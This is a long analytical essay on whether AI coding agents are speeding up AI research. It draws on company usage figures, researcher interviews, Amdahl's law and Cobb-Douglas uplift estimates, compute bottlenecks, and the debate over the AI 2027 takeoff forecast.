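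OpenAI has not published the full set of tasks, their weights, or the formula that combines them, so readers can't tell whether GPT-5.6 Sol improved at everything or made large gains on a few heavily weighted tasks. The 57.9% figure doesn't mean that the model passes 57.9% of the tasks, or that OpenAI is 57.9% of the way to recursive self-improvement. The 16-point rise is reasonable evidence that the newer model is better at OpenAI's chosen tasks, but it shows little beyond that.

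OpenAI's data on daily use are easier to interpret. By mid-August, its research organization was running agents for a total of 3.1 eight-hour days for every workday of human labour. Before June, agents had run for less time in total than people had worked. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth used more than $7,000 worth.

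These figures measure how much AI the researchers use, not what they get from it. Four agents that each run for a little over six hours add up to 3.1 workdays whether or not they solve the problem. eWeek points out that the number shows how much work OpenAI gives to agents but doesn't show how many researchers they could replace.

OpenAI also reports that its researchers ran more experiments per person in August than at any time since it began tracking this in January 2025. Experiment counts are a closer measure of research output than lines of code. But the company's compute grew significantly over the same period, so researchers might have run more experiments even without better agents. High-level planning was still a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote.

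Some of the most persuasive evidence is less formal. Several OpenAI teams held office hours to help researchers fix their experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts to one of the main internal help channels also declined, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that replaced it. People have little reason to stop asking for help unless they are getting it elsewhere, so agents have probably removed a source of delay.

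### Google's figures

Google has said that long-running agents helped to refine its next model, according to 虎嗅网, but it gave no numbers. In a June 2025 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI was suggesting more than 30% of the company's new code and estimated that this had made its engineers about 10% faster. Both figures are old and cover all of Google's engineering, not only AI research. Even so, they show that the gain in speed can be much smaller than the share of code that AI suggests.

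## How much of an AI researcher's time goes on coding?

Before AI tools, AI researchers probably spent about half their time coding, but that figure is close to a guess. Kwa, who considers the true share very uncertain, used 50% to estimate what Anthropic's eightfold rise in code meant for its researchers, because it was roughly the median of what people found reasonable when asked. The other evidence is a few interviews with AI researchers and some figures for programmers in general. The share matters because an AI that only writes code can directly save only the hours that researchers spend coding.

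### What researchers do when they are not coding

Owen (2024) interviewed eight researchers and engineers for Epoch AI, and the resulting paper, *Automation of AI R&D*, is one of the fullest accounts of the job. Three of them worked, or had recently worked, at large AI companies. The others came from open-source projects, universities and a start-up.

A project often begins with reading, and seven of the eight interviewees mentioned studying other people's papers and code, partly to check that an idea is new. Researchers then form a hypothesis and design the experiment, as in the earlier example of the long mathematics solutions. Someone also has to secure computing power, and one interviewee kept a big spreadsheet of planned experiments and when each was due to run. Then the researchers wait for the runs to finish.

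To interpret results, researchers may read through a model's wrong answers to find what they have in common. Six interviewees stressed communication, mostly informal conversations within a project, and often treated papers and documentation as an afterthought. Researchers also review one another's code, go to meetings and decide which lines of work to drop.

These activities overlap. A bug or a strange result can start a smaller cycle of hypothesis and experiment inside the main one, so an hour of debugging may be partly coding and partly research. For this reason, Owen could not quantify the time spent on planning. Six interviewees called planning and forming hypotheses extremely important, but their descriptions suggested these took little time. All eight described engineering and debugging as time-consuming, though the more senior interviewees did less of it because they managed others.

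One sceptical interviewee thought that writing the code for a new idea was part of the research, because it makes the researcher notice every decision, which helps when something later goes wrong. If that is right, researchers do some of their thinking while coding, and one who hands the code to an AI may have to spend part of the saved time working out what the AI did.

### The available figures

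Owen asked how much time the interviewees would save if AI could carry out well-defined experiments. For comparison, *The AI-Native Developer* breaks down the working week of software developers in general.

| Source | Whose time | Activity | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa | AI researchers before AI tools | Coding | About 50% |
| Owen | One interviewee | Implementing and running well-defined experiments | 60% |
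| Owen | A second interviewee | Implementing and running well-defined experiments | "Hours or days in a multi-month project" |
| Owen | A third interviewee | Debugging, broadly defined | About 70% of coding time |
| *The AI-Native Developer* | Software developers | Writing code | 14% |
| *The AI-Native Developer* | Software developers | Debugging | 11% |

The interviewee who said 60% had spent at least a month implementing versions of one language model component. The one who said "hours or days" thought this kind of implementation was fairly simple, and that the hardest bugs were those that gave wrong results without an error message. An average for all AI researchers would hide large differences like this one.

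Software developers spend 25% of their week writing and debugging code, half of Kwa's figure of 50% for AI researchers. They also spend 7% on customer support and 11% on security and compliance, which AI researchers presumably do less of. Without those two activities, coding would take up about 30% of the remaining time. If people who program for a living spend so little of the week on it, guesses about researchers could easily be too high, though 50% could still be right because researchers' jobs differ in other ways too.

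METR (2026) collected more direct evidence by surveying 349 technical workers, including 71 researchers, between February and April. METR asked them how they divided their time between activities but did not have the capacity to analyse the answers, which may not be very reliable. By far the most common fault in the data was that a person's minimum figures for each activity added up to at least 150% of their total time. Many people evidently struggle to estimate how they spend their own week, let alone how a typical researcher spends one.

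In 2024, all eight researchers Owen interviewed thought that automation over the next five years would centre on tasks such as coding and debugging, not on forming hypotheses or analysing results. The two most optimistic expected that by 2029 AI agents would be implementing experiments from a researcher's plain description. One of the pessimists thought that coding assistants might improve productivity by 20% to 50% at most. By mid-2026 Claude was already carrying out well-specified experiments at Anthropic. The interviewees were right about which work AI would take over first, but most expected it to happen more slowly.

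### Working hours, waiting time and value

People who disagree about how much of research is coding often mix up coding's share of a researcher's working hours, of the time a project takes from start to finish, and of the value of the result.

Suppose the project on long mathematics solutions takes 20 working days (all the figures in this example are invented). The researcher works on it for 48 hours and spends 24 of them coding, so coding is 50% of the working time. But 24 hours is only three working days, or 15% of the project's duration. The researcher's other work takes another three days, and for the remaining 14 the project is waiting for chips or for models to train. If AI wrote all the code instantly, the researcher's working time would halve, but the project would still take 17 days.

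The researcher can do other work during those 14 days, but can't start any experiment that depends on the result of the first.

The best evidence on waiting comes from *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought. In March 2024, Forethought interviewed five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. It asked them to imagine that 30 AI copies replaced each employee at their company, with the same skills but thinking 30 times as fast. The company would have 900 times as much thinking, while its computing power would grow only at the usual rate. The researchers guessed that AI progress would be two to 20 times faster. Most saw the time experiments take to run as the main constraint, and one said there was already a backlog of experiments waiting for compute.

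If almost unlimited thinking only doubled the speed of progress, about half of the time research takes today would be waiting that more thought couldn't remove. If it made progress 20 times faster, that waiting would be 5% or less of the time. This reading of the answers is rough, because the researchers also thought that better planning would get more out of each experiment. The answers vary widely, and Forethought doesn't claim that the five people, whom it found through its own contacts, represent the whole field.

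The interviews also suggest that the share of time spent on coding depends on the size of the experiment. The time needed to write the code usually limits small experiments, so faster coding would let researchers run many more of them. Large experiments spend more of their time running, and researchers lose little time to bugs at that stage because they have usually tested the code on a smaller scale first. In the mathematics example, faster coding would help most with the first test on two small models and least with the later repeats on bigger ones. One researcher warned that many small experiments cannot always replace a large one, because some methods work only at scale.

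The project's value is harder to divide between tasks than its hours. Choosing the idea might take only four of the 48 hours, about 8%, but a bad choice would waste the other 44. A serious bug in the code could also ruin the result. Because the project needs both a good idea and working code, neither contributes a fixed percentage of its value. We can only ask how much the result would improve if the researcher did a little more work on either, or did it better.

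In METR's survey, the median respondent thought that AI made them three times as fast, but the median estimates of the value they produced were only 1.4 to 2 times what it would have been without AI, depending on how METR phrased the question. METR had expected speed and value to differ because AI encourages low-value extra work. It gives the example of someone who spends a tenth of the week building a small website that would have taken 30 times as long without AI. That person's work for the week would have taken at least 3.9 weeks without AI, even if hardly anyone needed the website.

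### Is AI research mostly engineering?

Anthropic shares Clark's view that progress in AI comes mostly from methodical engineering, and both quote Thomas Edison's remark that genius is 1% inspiration and 99% perspiration. Anthropic says that years pass between fundamental new ideas such as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Clark adds that much research consists of rerunning experiments with different settings, and that many of a researcher's tasks, such as cleaning data or launching experiments, take only a few hours each.

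Anthropic describes setting the direction of research as a "single-digit fraction" of the work, but gives no measurement. The phrase is better read as a share of all the tasks in a project, whoever does them. It can't mean a fixed share of people's hours, because Anthropic imagines people spending most of their time setting direction while Claude handles the rest. Setting direction could still determine whether the other tasks are worth doing, even if it makes up only a few percent of the total.

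Anthropic concludes from this that each person could direct far more work than before, even if Claude never develops good research taste. That is plausible as long as directing each project takes little time. Clark's forecast of full automation is a stronger claim, because AI would have to do the directing too.

In *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* (2025), Daniel Paleka argues against extending METR's time horizons from software to AI research. He says large research projects contain a lot of "dark matter", work that doesn't fit neatly into any category of task, and also require taste and new ideas, which nobody really knows how to train an AI to have. He doesn't estimate how much of a project this makes up.

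However, Paleka also expects large gains from AI that helps researchers without replacing them. He lists tasks such as writing code, running and monitoring experiments, and spotting anomalies in data, which he says take up a significant amount of a researcher's time. He and Clark largely agree about how researchers spend their time, but disagree about whether an AI that does more and more of these tasks is getting closer to doing the whole job.

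Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* uses history to argue against forecasts based on coding. Programmers have been automating their own work for decades, first with libraries of ready-made code and more recently with AI tools. Research did not speed up dramatically as a result, which suggests other parts of the job held it back.

This is relevant evidence, but it is hard to know how slow research would have been without those libraries. Earlier tools automated programming a piece at a time, whereas AI now writes most of the code at Anthropic. The essay's count of tasks is for medical scientists. Epoch AI estimates that only six of the 14 tasks listed for them need nothing beyond abstract reasoning, which includes coding. Many of the others involve toxic materials, tissue samples or laboratory equipment, so the count is weak evidence about people who train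 language models.

Owen's interviews support Clark's description of how researchers spend their hours, but not the further conclusion that the rest of the job is minor. Most of the interviewees said that a project depends heavily on its planning.

### Why the share changes when coding becomes cheap

Even an accurate figure for coding time would soon be out of date. If a researcher spends 20 hours of a 40-hour week on code and AI makes the coding four times faster, the same work takes 25 hours, five of them coding, so coding falls from 50% of the time to 20%. The share could then change again, depending on how the researcher uses the 15 spare hours. They might run more experiments, which would need more planning and interpretation, or build tools, which would mean more coding.

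Kwa calculated how much the share of researchers' time spent on coding could have changed at Anthropic, given that people there were producing eight times as much code. The share could have fallen from 50% to about 17% if extra code is of little use without more of the other work, or risen to 83% if extra code can easily replace other work. Anthropic could find out which is closer by measuring how its researchers now spend their time.

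Extra code also takes extra time to review. A team that used to spend five hours a week reviewing its code would need 40 hours to review eight times as much with the same care and at the same speed. This is how human review became a bottleneck at Anthropic. The company expects people to stop writing code entirely once Claude's code is as good as theirs, and to review code instead. If they can't review code as quickly as Claude produces it, review will limit how fast the company can develop AI.

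One Anthropic employee had already gone about five months without writing any code. Someone like this could still spend most of the week giving agents instructions and checking their work. If a survey doesn't specify whether that counts as coding, its respondents' answers can't be compared.

AI can also help with reviewing, as Claude now does at Anthropic, but then something else is likely to become the bottleneck. Anthropic says its staff already come up with far more ideas, tools and projects than the company can pursue, so it has to spend more effort choosing among them.

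Data on programmers outside AI research show a similar pattern. Anthropic found that the share of Claude Code sessions spent on debugging fell by nearly half in seven months, while people typically still made most of the decisions about what to do. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, a study of more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub, estimated that successive AI tools had raised the number of changes developers saved by 180%, but the number of projects by only 50%. Later steps may be holding projects up, or people who work with agents may save smaller changes more often, which would exaggerate the 180% figure.

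### Tracking how researchers spend their time

Owen suggested recording researchers' screens to replace their rough estimates with measurements. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) developed a similar idea into one of the 14 measures proposed in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*. They did so because benchmark scores may not reflect how much of the real work companies have automated.

Chan and colleagues propose using software to identify what is on a researcher's screen and sort the time into categories. Some categories cover traditional work, such as coding, designing experiments, reading papers and meetings. Others cover work with AI, such as instructing coding agents, reviewing their output and correcting their behaviour. Companies would report the average and median share of time in each category and track how these change. Writing code and reviewing an AI's code would be separate categories,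 so the results would not depend on what counts as coding. Chan and colleagues would regard a shift from traditional work to work with AI as strong evidence of automation.

The software would miss time people spend thinking away from their desks, and it could not measure how much mental effort an hour of review takes. The shares could also change because a company had new priorities, even if AI had not improved. Employees might object to the monitoring, and detailed results could reveal a company's plans to competitors. Chan and colleagues still rate the proposal as moderately feasible, and expect it to become easier as AI gets better at sorting the data.

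Kwa's calculation starts from the share of time researchers spent on coding before they had AI. A company that started tracking time now would mostly record how its researchers work with AI, because few of them still work without it. Old calendars and records of code changes might allow a rough reconstruction of the earlier share. To measure waiting as well, the company would need to combine the time records with logs of when each experiment was queued for chips, started and finished.

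## If coding gets faster, how much faster does research get?

If AI makes coding eight times faster, research speeds up by less, because researchers still have to do the rest of the job. The size of the speedup depends on how much of their time they used to spend coding and what they do with the hours they save. For a researcher who used to code half the time, the simplest calculation gives a speedup of 1.8 times, while one that allows for changes in how they work gives 2.8 times.

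### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer engineer Gene Amdahl argued that speeding up one part of a computation can't save more time than that part took. The same reasoning, now known as Amdahl's law, applies to a researcher's week. If β is the share of time that went on coding before AI, and g is the coding speedup, then the researcher uplift U is

U = 1 / (β/g + 1 − β)

Suppose a project needs 20 hours of coding and 20 hours of other work. If coding becomes eight times faster, the coding takes 2.5 hours and the project takes 22.5 hours instead of 40. The uplift is 40/22.5, or about 1.78. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, the other 20 hours would remain, so the uplift could never exceed 2.

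| Coding share before AI | Uplift if coding is 8 times faster | Uplift if coding takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.36 | 1.43 |
| 50% | 1.78 | 2.00 |
| 70% | 2.58 | 3.33 |

If coding takes up half of research time, making it instant rather than eight times faster speeds up research by only another 12%. Once coding is this fast, the overall speedup depends much more on the share of research time spent coding than on further gains in coding speed.

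Amdahl's law holds only if every project needs the same mix of code and other work as before, and researchers may well change the mix when code becomes faster to write. In the example of the long mathematics solutions, a researcher might once have spent a day deciding which of three ways of filtering the data to try. With an agent, it may be quicker to build all three and compare them. The extra code then replaces some of the thinking, so Amdahl's law understates the gain.

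If the mix of coding and other work stays fixed, code output rises by the same factor as everything else. A researcher with an uplift of 1.78 would finish 1.78 times as many projects and write 1.78 times as much code. If coding was half the job, even instant coding could only double the amount of code, yet Anthropic's engineers are adding eight times as much as they used to. A fixed mix would allow that only if coding had been at least 87.5% of the job. Otherwise, either the mix has changed or much of the new code isn't like the old code.

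### What eight times as much code implies

In July 2026 Kwa used the eightfold rise to estimate researcher uplift at Anthropic. The estimate relies on a production function, a formula that economists use to relate the amount of output to the amounts of the inputs. The most common one is the Cobb-Douglas function:

research output = (code)^β × (other work)^(1−β)

If the amount of code rises by a factor M and the amount of other work stays the same, the uplift is M^β, where β is the coding share. With eight times as much code and a coding share of 50%, the uplift is √8, or about 2.83.

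In this model, researchers spend the same share of their time on coding however fast it gets, so eight times as much code means coding is eight times faster. The result can therefore be compared with the 1.78 from Amdahl's law, and the two differ only because this model assumes extra code can make up for a shortage of other work.

Kwa kept the coding share at 50% for simplicity and wrote that a more thorough analysis should vary it. The uplift is 1.87 with a share of 30% and 4.29 with a share of 70%. Using a single share is a serious limitation because there is little evidence about its true value.

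An uplift of 2.83 means that AI is as useful to Anthropic as having everyone work 2.83 times as fast at everything, without AI. As a reader of Redwood Research pointed out, people who were simply faster would still produce less code than people with AI, because writing code by hand would still take them a long time compared with their other tasks. In Kwa's model, the faster staff produce 2.83 times as much of everything, including code, while Anthropic's real staff produce eight times as much code and the same amount of everything else. The Cobb-Douglas function treats these as equally productive, which is a strong assumption about how useful code is by itself.

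### How well can code replace other work?

Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If code becomes 1% cheaper relative to other work, researchers will use about σ% more code for each unit of other work. When σ is 0, the two are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. When σ is high, one can stand in for the other, like butter and margarine. The Cobb-Douglas function is the case where σ is 1. For any other value, the uplift is

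U = [β × g^(σ−1) + 1 − β]^(1/(σ−1))

Setting σ to 0 turns this formula into Amdahl's law, so Amdahl's law and the Cobb-Douglas result are two cases of the same model.

If we knew only that coding had become eight times faster, the estimated uplift would depend heavily on σ. At a 50% share, the uplift would be 1.78 if σ were 0, 2.83 if it were 1, and 4.5 if it were 2. But Anthropic published how much code people produce, which depends on both how fast they code and how much time they choose to spend coding. Kwa worked out which combinations of speed and time could produce eight times as much code.

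| σ | Coding speedup needed | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift barely changes from row to row. METR's *Uplift is insensitive to σ, assuming ~8× code output* attributes this to two effects that nearly cancel. If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers spend less of their time coding, so coding must have become far more than eight times faster to produce about eight times as much code, but each additional line adds less value. If code is a good substitute, researchers spend more time coding, so the speedup must be smaller, but they benefit more from it.

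The effects cancel only because output happens to have risen about eightfold. When σ is close to 1, Kwa's approximation is

change in ln U ≈ β(1 − β) × [(ln M)²/2 − ln M] × (σ − 1)

The term in square brackets is zero when ln M is 2, or M is about 7.4, and it is still only 0.08 when M is 8. If code output rose to 20 times its old level, the uplift at a 50% share would range from 3.4 to 6.0 as σ went from 0.5 to 2. Anthropic's output per person was 2.5 times its old level in the fourth quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second, so it may already have passed the range where the bracketed term is close to zero.

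### Does the extra code rule out a bottleneck?

Kwa also concludes from the eightfold rise that σ is at least 0.5. If σ were 0, code output could at most have doubled. A value of 0.3 would require coding to be 114 times faster and researchers to spend only 3.5% of their time on it, which Kwa considers implausible.

METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) offers a rough check. Its largest estimate for any of METR's own staff was about 13-fold. If Anthropic's staff could also gain at most 13-fold, σ would have to be at least about 0.7. However, Anthropic's figure covers a later period, when its staff had better models.

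This is a good argument against the strictest version of the critics' claim, that extra code is useless without an equal increase in ideas and judgement. But it doesn't show that faster coding can speed up research without limit. The economists Jones and Tonetti say production has "weak links" when σ is below 1, because even an infinite amount of some tasks leaves total output finite. If σ were 0.5 and the coding share 50%, infinitely fast coding would make researchers only four times as productive.

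The argument also assumes that new code is worth as much as old code and that researchers divide their time sensibly. One commenter on Kwa's note pointed out that someone who is confident that code can't replace other work so easily could instead conclude that people at Anthropic are writing a lot of code that does little for research. Kwa acknowledges that coding with AI is often more fun than coding used to be, which might lead people to do more of it than the research needs. Counting lines of code may also encourage this, even if the company doesn't reward people for writing more.

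### Is the new code worth as much as the old?

At a 50% coding share, the Cobb-Douglas uplift falls below 2 if useful code has risen less than fourfold. Given the eightfold rise in total code, more than half of the code now written would have to be padding of some kind.

AI may write more lines of code than a person to do the same job. In METR's trial with open-source programmers, ten people completed some tasks with AI and some without. Their changes were longer with AI, by a factor of somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57. Kwa's central estimate, described in the note as "sketchy", is 1.83. Adjusting for it would reduce the eightfold rise to about 4.4 times and the uplift to 2.1. Commenters guessed at factors from 1.25 to 2.5, and one person replied that an easy test would be to have an AI delete every unnecessary line from samples of human and AI code and compare how much each shrinks.

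Kwa doubts that wordier code accounts for more than about half of the rise in output. AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code when output was 2.5 times the old level. Newer models don't seem much wordier than earlier ones, so something else must explain most of the increase from 2.5 times to 8 times. But if researchers now produce so much code that they no longer read it, the code could become more bloated without anyone noticing.

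Some of the new code may also have little value. In an earlier survey by Anthropic, staff said that 27% of their work with Claude was on tasks nobody would otherwise have done. If 27% of the code had no value, output would have risen 5.8 times and the uplift would be 2.4. This adjustment is crude because the survey measured work, not lines of code, and some of those tasks were presumably worthwhile.

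Kwa argues that such code can't be completely worthless. Most people at METR become less than 25 times faster on these tasks. If they still choose to spend an hour on one instead of on ordinary work, the result should be worth at least 1/25, or 4%, as much as ordinary code that would take as long to write by hand. This minimum is very low, and it assumes that people choose their tasks well.

A reader of Redwood Research raised a stronger objection to the idea that the extra code has little value. The reader argued that programmers at well-run companies are responsible for the quality of the code they submit, even when AI wrote it, so standards would have had to fall a long way for the extra code to be worth little. But well-written code can still do nothing for research. One commenter on Kwa's note thought most of the new code was probably for products such as Claude Code, which bring in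 customers but don't improve the next model.

AI probably also helps more with unimportant code than with code where mistakes matter. Kwa modeled this by dividing code into low-stakes and high-stakes kinds that can't easily replace each other, and by setting the speedup on high-stakes code at the cube root of the speedup on low-stakes code. For example, if low-stakes coding became 27 times faster, high-stakes coding would become three times faster. If researchers split their coding time equally between the two before AI, eight times as much code implies that low-stakes coding is 22.6 times faster and high-stakes coding 2.8 times faster, for an uplift of 2.49. The uplift rises from 2.33 to 2.66 as the low-stakes share of coding time falls from 90% to 30%. If AI code is also 1.83 times as long, the uplift rises from 1.84 to 2.08 over the same range.

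Nate Rush, one of several METR colleagues who disagree with parts of the analysis, thinks the discounts could be larger. If AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, Anthropic would have roughly 2.5 times as much real code. At a 50% share, that gives an uplift of only 1.6. Rush finds an uplift of 2 plausible but objects to relying so heavily on a single measure.

However, the calculation counts only AI's help with code. If AI also made the other half of the job 1.3 times faster, the original estimate would rise from 2.83 to 3.22. After weighing all this, Kwa settles on a central estimate of about 2.5.

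That seems somewhat too high. With Kwa's adjustments for wordiness and low-stakes code, the range is centred on about 2, and the whole range still assumes a coding share of 50%. With a 30% share and 4.4 times as much code, the uplift would be 1.56.

### From faster researchers to faster progress

Experiments also need chips, so a company's research speeds up by less than its researchers do. Greenblatt's formula gives labour an exponent of 0.55 and compute an exponent of 0.45. If compute stays the same, a labour uplift of 2.83 makes AI R&D 2.83^0.55, or about 1.77, times as fast. Doubling the speed of AI R&D takes an uplift of 2^(1/0.55), or about 3.5.

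| Assumption about Anthropic's code, at a 50% coding share | Researcher uplift | R&D speedup |
|---|---|---|
| New code is as good as old code | 2.83 | 1.77 |
| AI helps most with low-stakes code | 2.33–2.66 | 1.59–1.71 |
| The same, and AI code is 1.83 times as long | 1.84–2.08 | 1.40–1.50 |
| Only 2.5 times as much real code | 1.58 | 1.29 |
| New code is as good as old, and other work is 1.3 times faster | 3.22 | 1.90 |

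Every case in the table, including Kwa's highest estimate, falls short of a doubling, so all of them are compatible with Anthropic's statement in April that its progress had not doubled.

Greenblatt chose the exponents 0.55 and 0.45 by judgement, not measurement. Redwood Research's explanation starts from the idea that if researchers worked X times as fast and had X times as much compute, research would go X times as fast. This means the exponents must add up to 1, but it doesn't determine the size of each. If the exponent for labour were 0.3, an uplift of 2.83 would make research only 1.37 times as fast, and doubling the speed of research would take an uplift of 10. If it were 0.7, the same uplift would make research 2.07 times as fast, and doubling its speed would take an uplift of only 2.7. Greenblatt intends the formula for changes of less than about thirtyfold.

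The figure of 3.5 is for doubling AI R&D alone. Anthropic's threshold covers all of its AI progress, for which Greenblatt's figure was 5.3, so the threshold may be further away than Kwa's comparison suggests. Even with the lowest labour exponent, the figure would be about 21, roughly half the 40 that Anthropic's statement seemed to imply.

Progress can speed up a great deal without crossing the threshold, because Anthropic doesn't count gains from extra compute. Kwa notes that compute is tripling every year, which by itself would multiply research effort by about 1.6 a year. If a company had eight times as much compute in two years, and its researchers reached an uplift of 3.5, its R&D would be 5.1 times as fast, but AI would account for only a factor of two in that speedup.

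### Can more thinking make up for a shortage of chips?

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate how well researchers' work can replace compute, which economists call the elasticity of substitution. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to see how compute per employee changed as chips became cheaper relative to wages. If companies respond to cheaper compute by using much more of it in place of staff, the elasticity is high.

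Their basic model gave an elasticity of 2.58, which means good researchers can make up for a lack of chips fairly easily. Their second model measured compute by the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. Those models have grown so quickly that such an experiment has become more expensive relative to wages, even though each calculation has become much cheaper. The second model gave an elasticity of −0.10, a negative value that is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from 0. An elasticity of 0 is the shoes case, in which faster researchers achieve nothing without more experiments.

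Neither estimate deserves much weight. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, and their staff numbers included people who don't do research. They based their research compute figures on a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. They warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong, because it amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed.

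Unless the elasticity is close to 0, its exact value has little effect on estimates of the present speedup, though it matters far more for forecasts of enormous ones. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a case equivalent to an elasticity of about 0.83, in which even unlimited researchers could make software progress at most about 30 times faster. With labour and compute weighted equally, an uplift of 2.83 would make research 1.64 times as fast in that case and 1.68 times as fast in a Cobb-Douglas model, which has no ceiling.

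### Is AI 2027 "a bet against Amdahl's law"?

The AI 2027 scenario forecasts enormous speedups. The analysis behind it, *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), estimates how long people would need to get from one milestone to the next without AI or extra compute, and then how much AI would shorten that time. The AI Futures Project has since replaced this model, but the argument over it is still the clearest debate about bottlenecks.

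| Milestone | R&D speedup | Median time to the next milestone with human researchers only |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 4 years, or none if the coder is already a superhuman researcher |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 years |
| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000 | – |

Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that their first milestone, a superhuman coder, would make coding about 100 times faster but AI R&D only about five times faster, because people would still have to wait for experiments, discuss the results and decide what to do next. If coding is 50% of the process and the mix of work stays fixed, Amdahl's law limits the overall speedup to a factor of 2. A fivefold speedup would require coding to be about 81% of the process. But they expected a company to change the mix, partly by setting its priorities more flexibly. Today,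 one team's experiments keep the chips busy while another team writes code, and there would be less reason to work this way if writing code took almost no time.

In *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, published in April 2025, Steve Newman objected mainly to the later milestones in AI 2027. The forecast fits more than a century of human research into a few years, which he argued is possible only if AI speeds up nearly every part of the work. Besides running experiments, people who build models collect and clean data, design evaluations, manage training runs and test for safety. Suppose there are 200 such activities, each making up at least 0.1% of the work, and AI doesn't help with ten of them. Those ten make up at least 1% of the work, so progress can be at most 100 times faster. For progress to be 2,000 times faster, the activities AI can't speed up would have to make up less than 0.05%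 of the work.

The AI 2027 forecasters had anticipated the objection with the example of an AI that is extremely good at choosing experiments but no help in carrying them out, which takes half of researchers' time. This AI could still more than double the pace of progress by choosing much better experiments. The example is sound, because Amdahl's law covers only how long the work takes, not how much each piece of work achieves. Newman replied that progress isn't simply the quality of the experiments multiplied by the speed of running them, and that AI would probably learn to carry out experiments long before it learned to choose them well. The order of events so far supports Newman's second point.

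Greenblatt replied that Newman had misunderstood the milestones. A superhuman AI researcher, as the forecast defines it, can do everything the best human researchers do, 30 times faster and in 30 times as many copies. It would therefore speed up every research activity at least 30 times. In Newman's example of the 200 activities, the limit on the overall speedup would rise from 100 to 3,000. Greenblatt thought the main constraint was compute. To illustrate, he asked Newman to imagine a billion copies of each of the 1,000 best mathematicians, all thinking 1,000 times faster. He argued that because pure mathematics needs hardly any compute, nothing would stop them from making progress more than 1,000 times faster.

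In *Updates from Comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, Newman accepted the point about definitions and withdrew the claim that Amdahl's law would limit progress once AI reached each milestone. But if a superhuman AI researcher has to be good at everything involved in building models, creating one should take longer, and companies would have to do it with weaker systems that still have gaps. Newman therefore thought the timing depended on how quickly AI improves at messy work whose results are hard to check. Greenblatt also thought the forecast's speedups were too high, but considered its estimates of how long humans alone would take to do the research somewhat too long. On balance, Greenblatt expected progress after the first milestone to be somewhat slower than in AI 2027.

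Amdahl's law still applies fully to current AI systems, because they are much better at some parts of research than at others.

### The slow company

Newman still found speedups of hundreds of times hard to believe. A commenter responded with a thought experiment about an AI company that has as much compute as OpenAI but only 300 employees, who are no better than the typical American machine-learning researcher and who think and write code 100 times more slowly. The commenter argued that this company would surely make much slower progress than OpenAI, and that if worse and slower researchers can hold a company back that much, better and faster ones should be able to speed it up by a similar amount.

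A fuller version compares three imaginary companies that can each do the same total amount of computing.

| | Slow company | Normal company | Automated company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800, none above today's median | 4,000, of mixed ability | 200,000, all as good as today's best |
| Chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

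The automated company represents AI researchers who think 50 times faster than people and so do 50 years of work in one calendar year. If the normal company could match the slow company's progress in a tenth of its year, the automated company should be at least ten times as fast as the normal one. The best guess given with the example is about 20 times. Greenblatt's formula gives 50^0.55, or 8.6 times, for the difference in thinking speed alone, though 50 is beyond the range it was meant for.

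Newman replied that the comparison may leave out important parts of improving a model besides thinking about algorithms, writing code and analysing data. Others pointed out that the slow company would have 625,000 chips for each employee and wouldn't know how to use them, since today's methods suit today's balance of people and chips. A company that had always had so many chips and so little time would have automated its experiments long ago, and would do much better than one suddenly put in that position. The example may therefore exaggerate how much slow researchers would hold a company back, and so how much fast ones would help.

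The comparison also assumes that extra thinking still helps beyond the level companies have already reached. Defenders of the thought experiment point out that it would be a strange coincidence if the benefits ran out there. But one participant in the debate noted that real AI researchers say they want more compute, which suggests that a lack of it already holds them back. Employees of the slow company would have less reason to ask for more, because they couldn't write code fast enough to use the chips they had, though automated searches might still use extra chips. If small experiments can't replace large ones, Whitfill and Wu's second model is the better guide, and even very fast researchers would soon have to wait for results. AI companies could make a better estimate possible by publishing how much compute they have spent on research each year and how large their experiments were.

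## Can AI do the parts of research that are not coding?

A company short of chips can't run every experiment its researchers think of, so it gains a lot from picking the right ones. Faster coding doesn't help with that choice. Several tests in 2026 tried to measure whether AI can choose experiments, judge results and come up with new ideas. AI matched or beat human experts when it had a fixed problem and a score to improve, but it did badly when it had to invent a method or judge the quality of its own findings.

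### Choosing experiments without writing the code

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures two parts of research taste: designing experiments and interpreting the results. The benchmark supplies the problem, so it doesn't test how well AI chooses what to work on.

Each project is split between two agents to keep coding skill from affecting the result. A "Researcher" describes experiments in words but can't run them. A "Coder", which is always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the programs, runs them and reports back. The Researcher then designs the next experiment. Each project gets 40 hours on one H100, a powerful AI chip. The Researcher's thinking time has no separate limit, but there is an overall limit of 120 hours.

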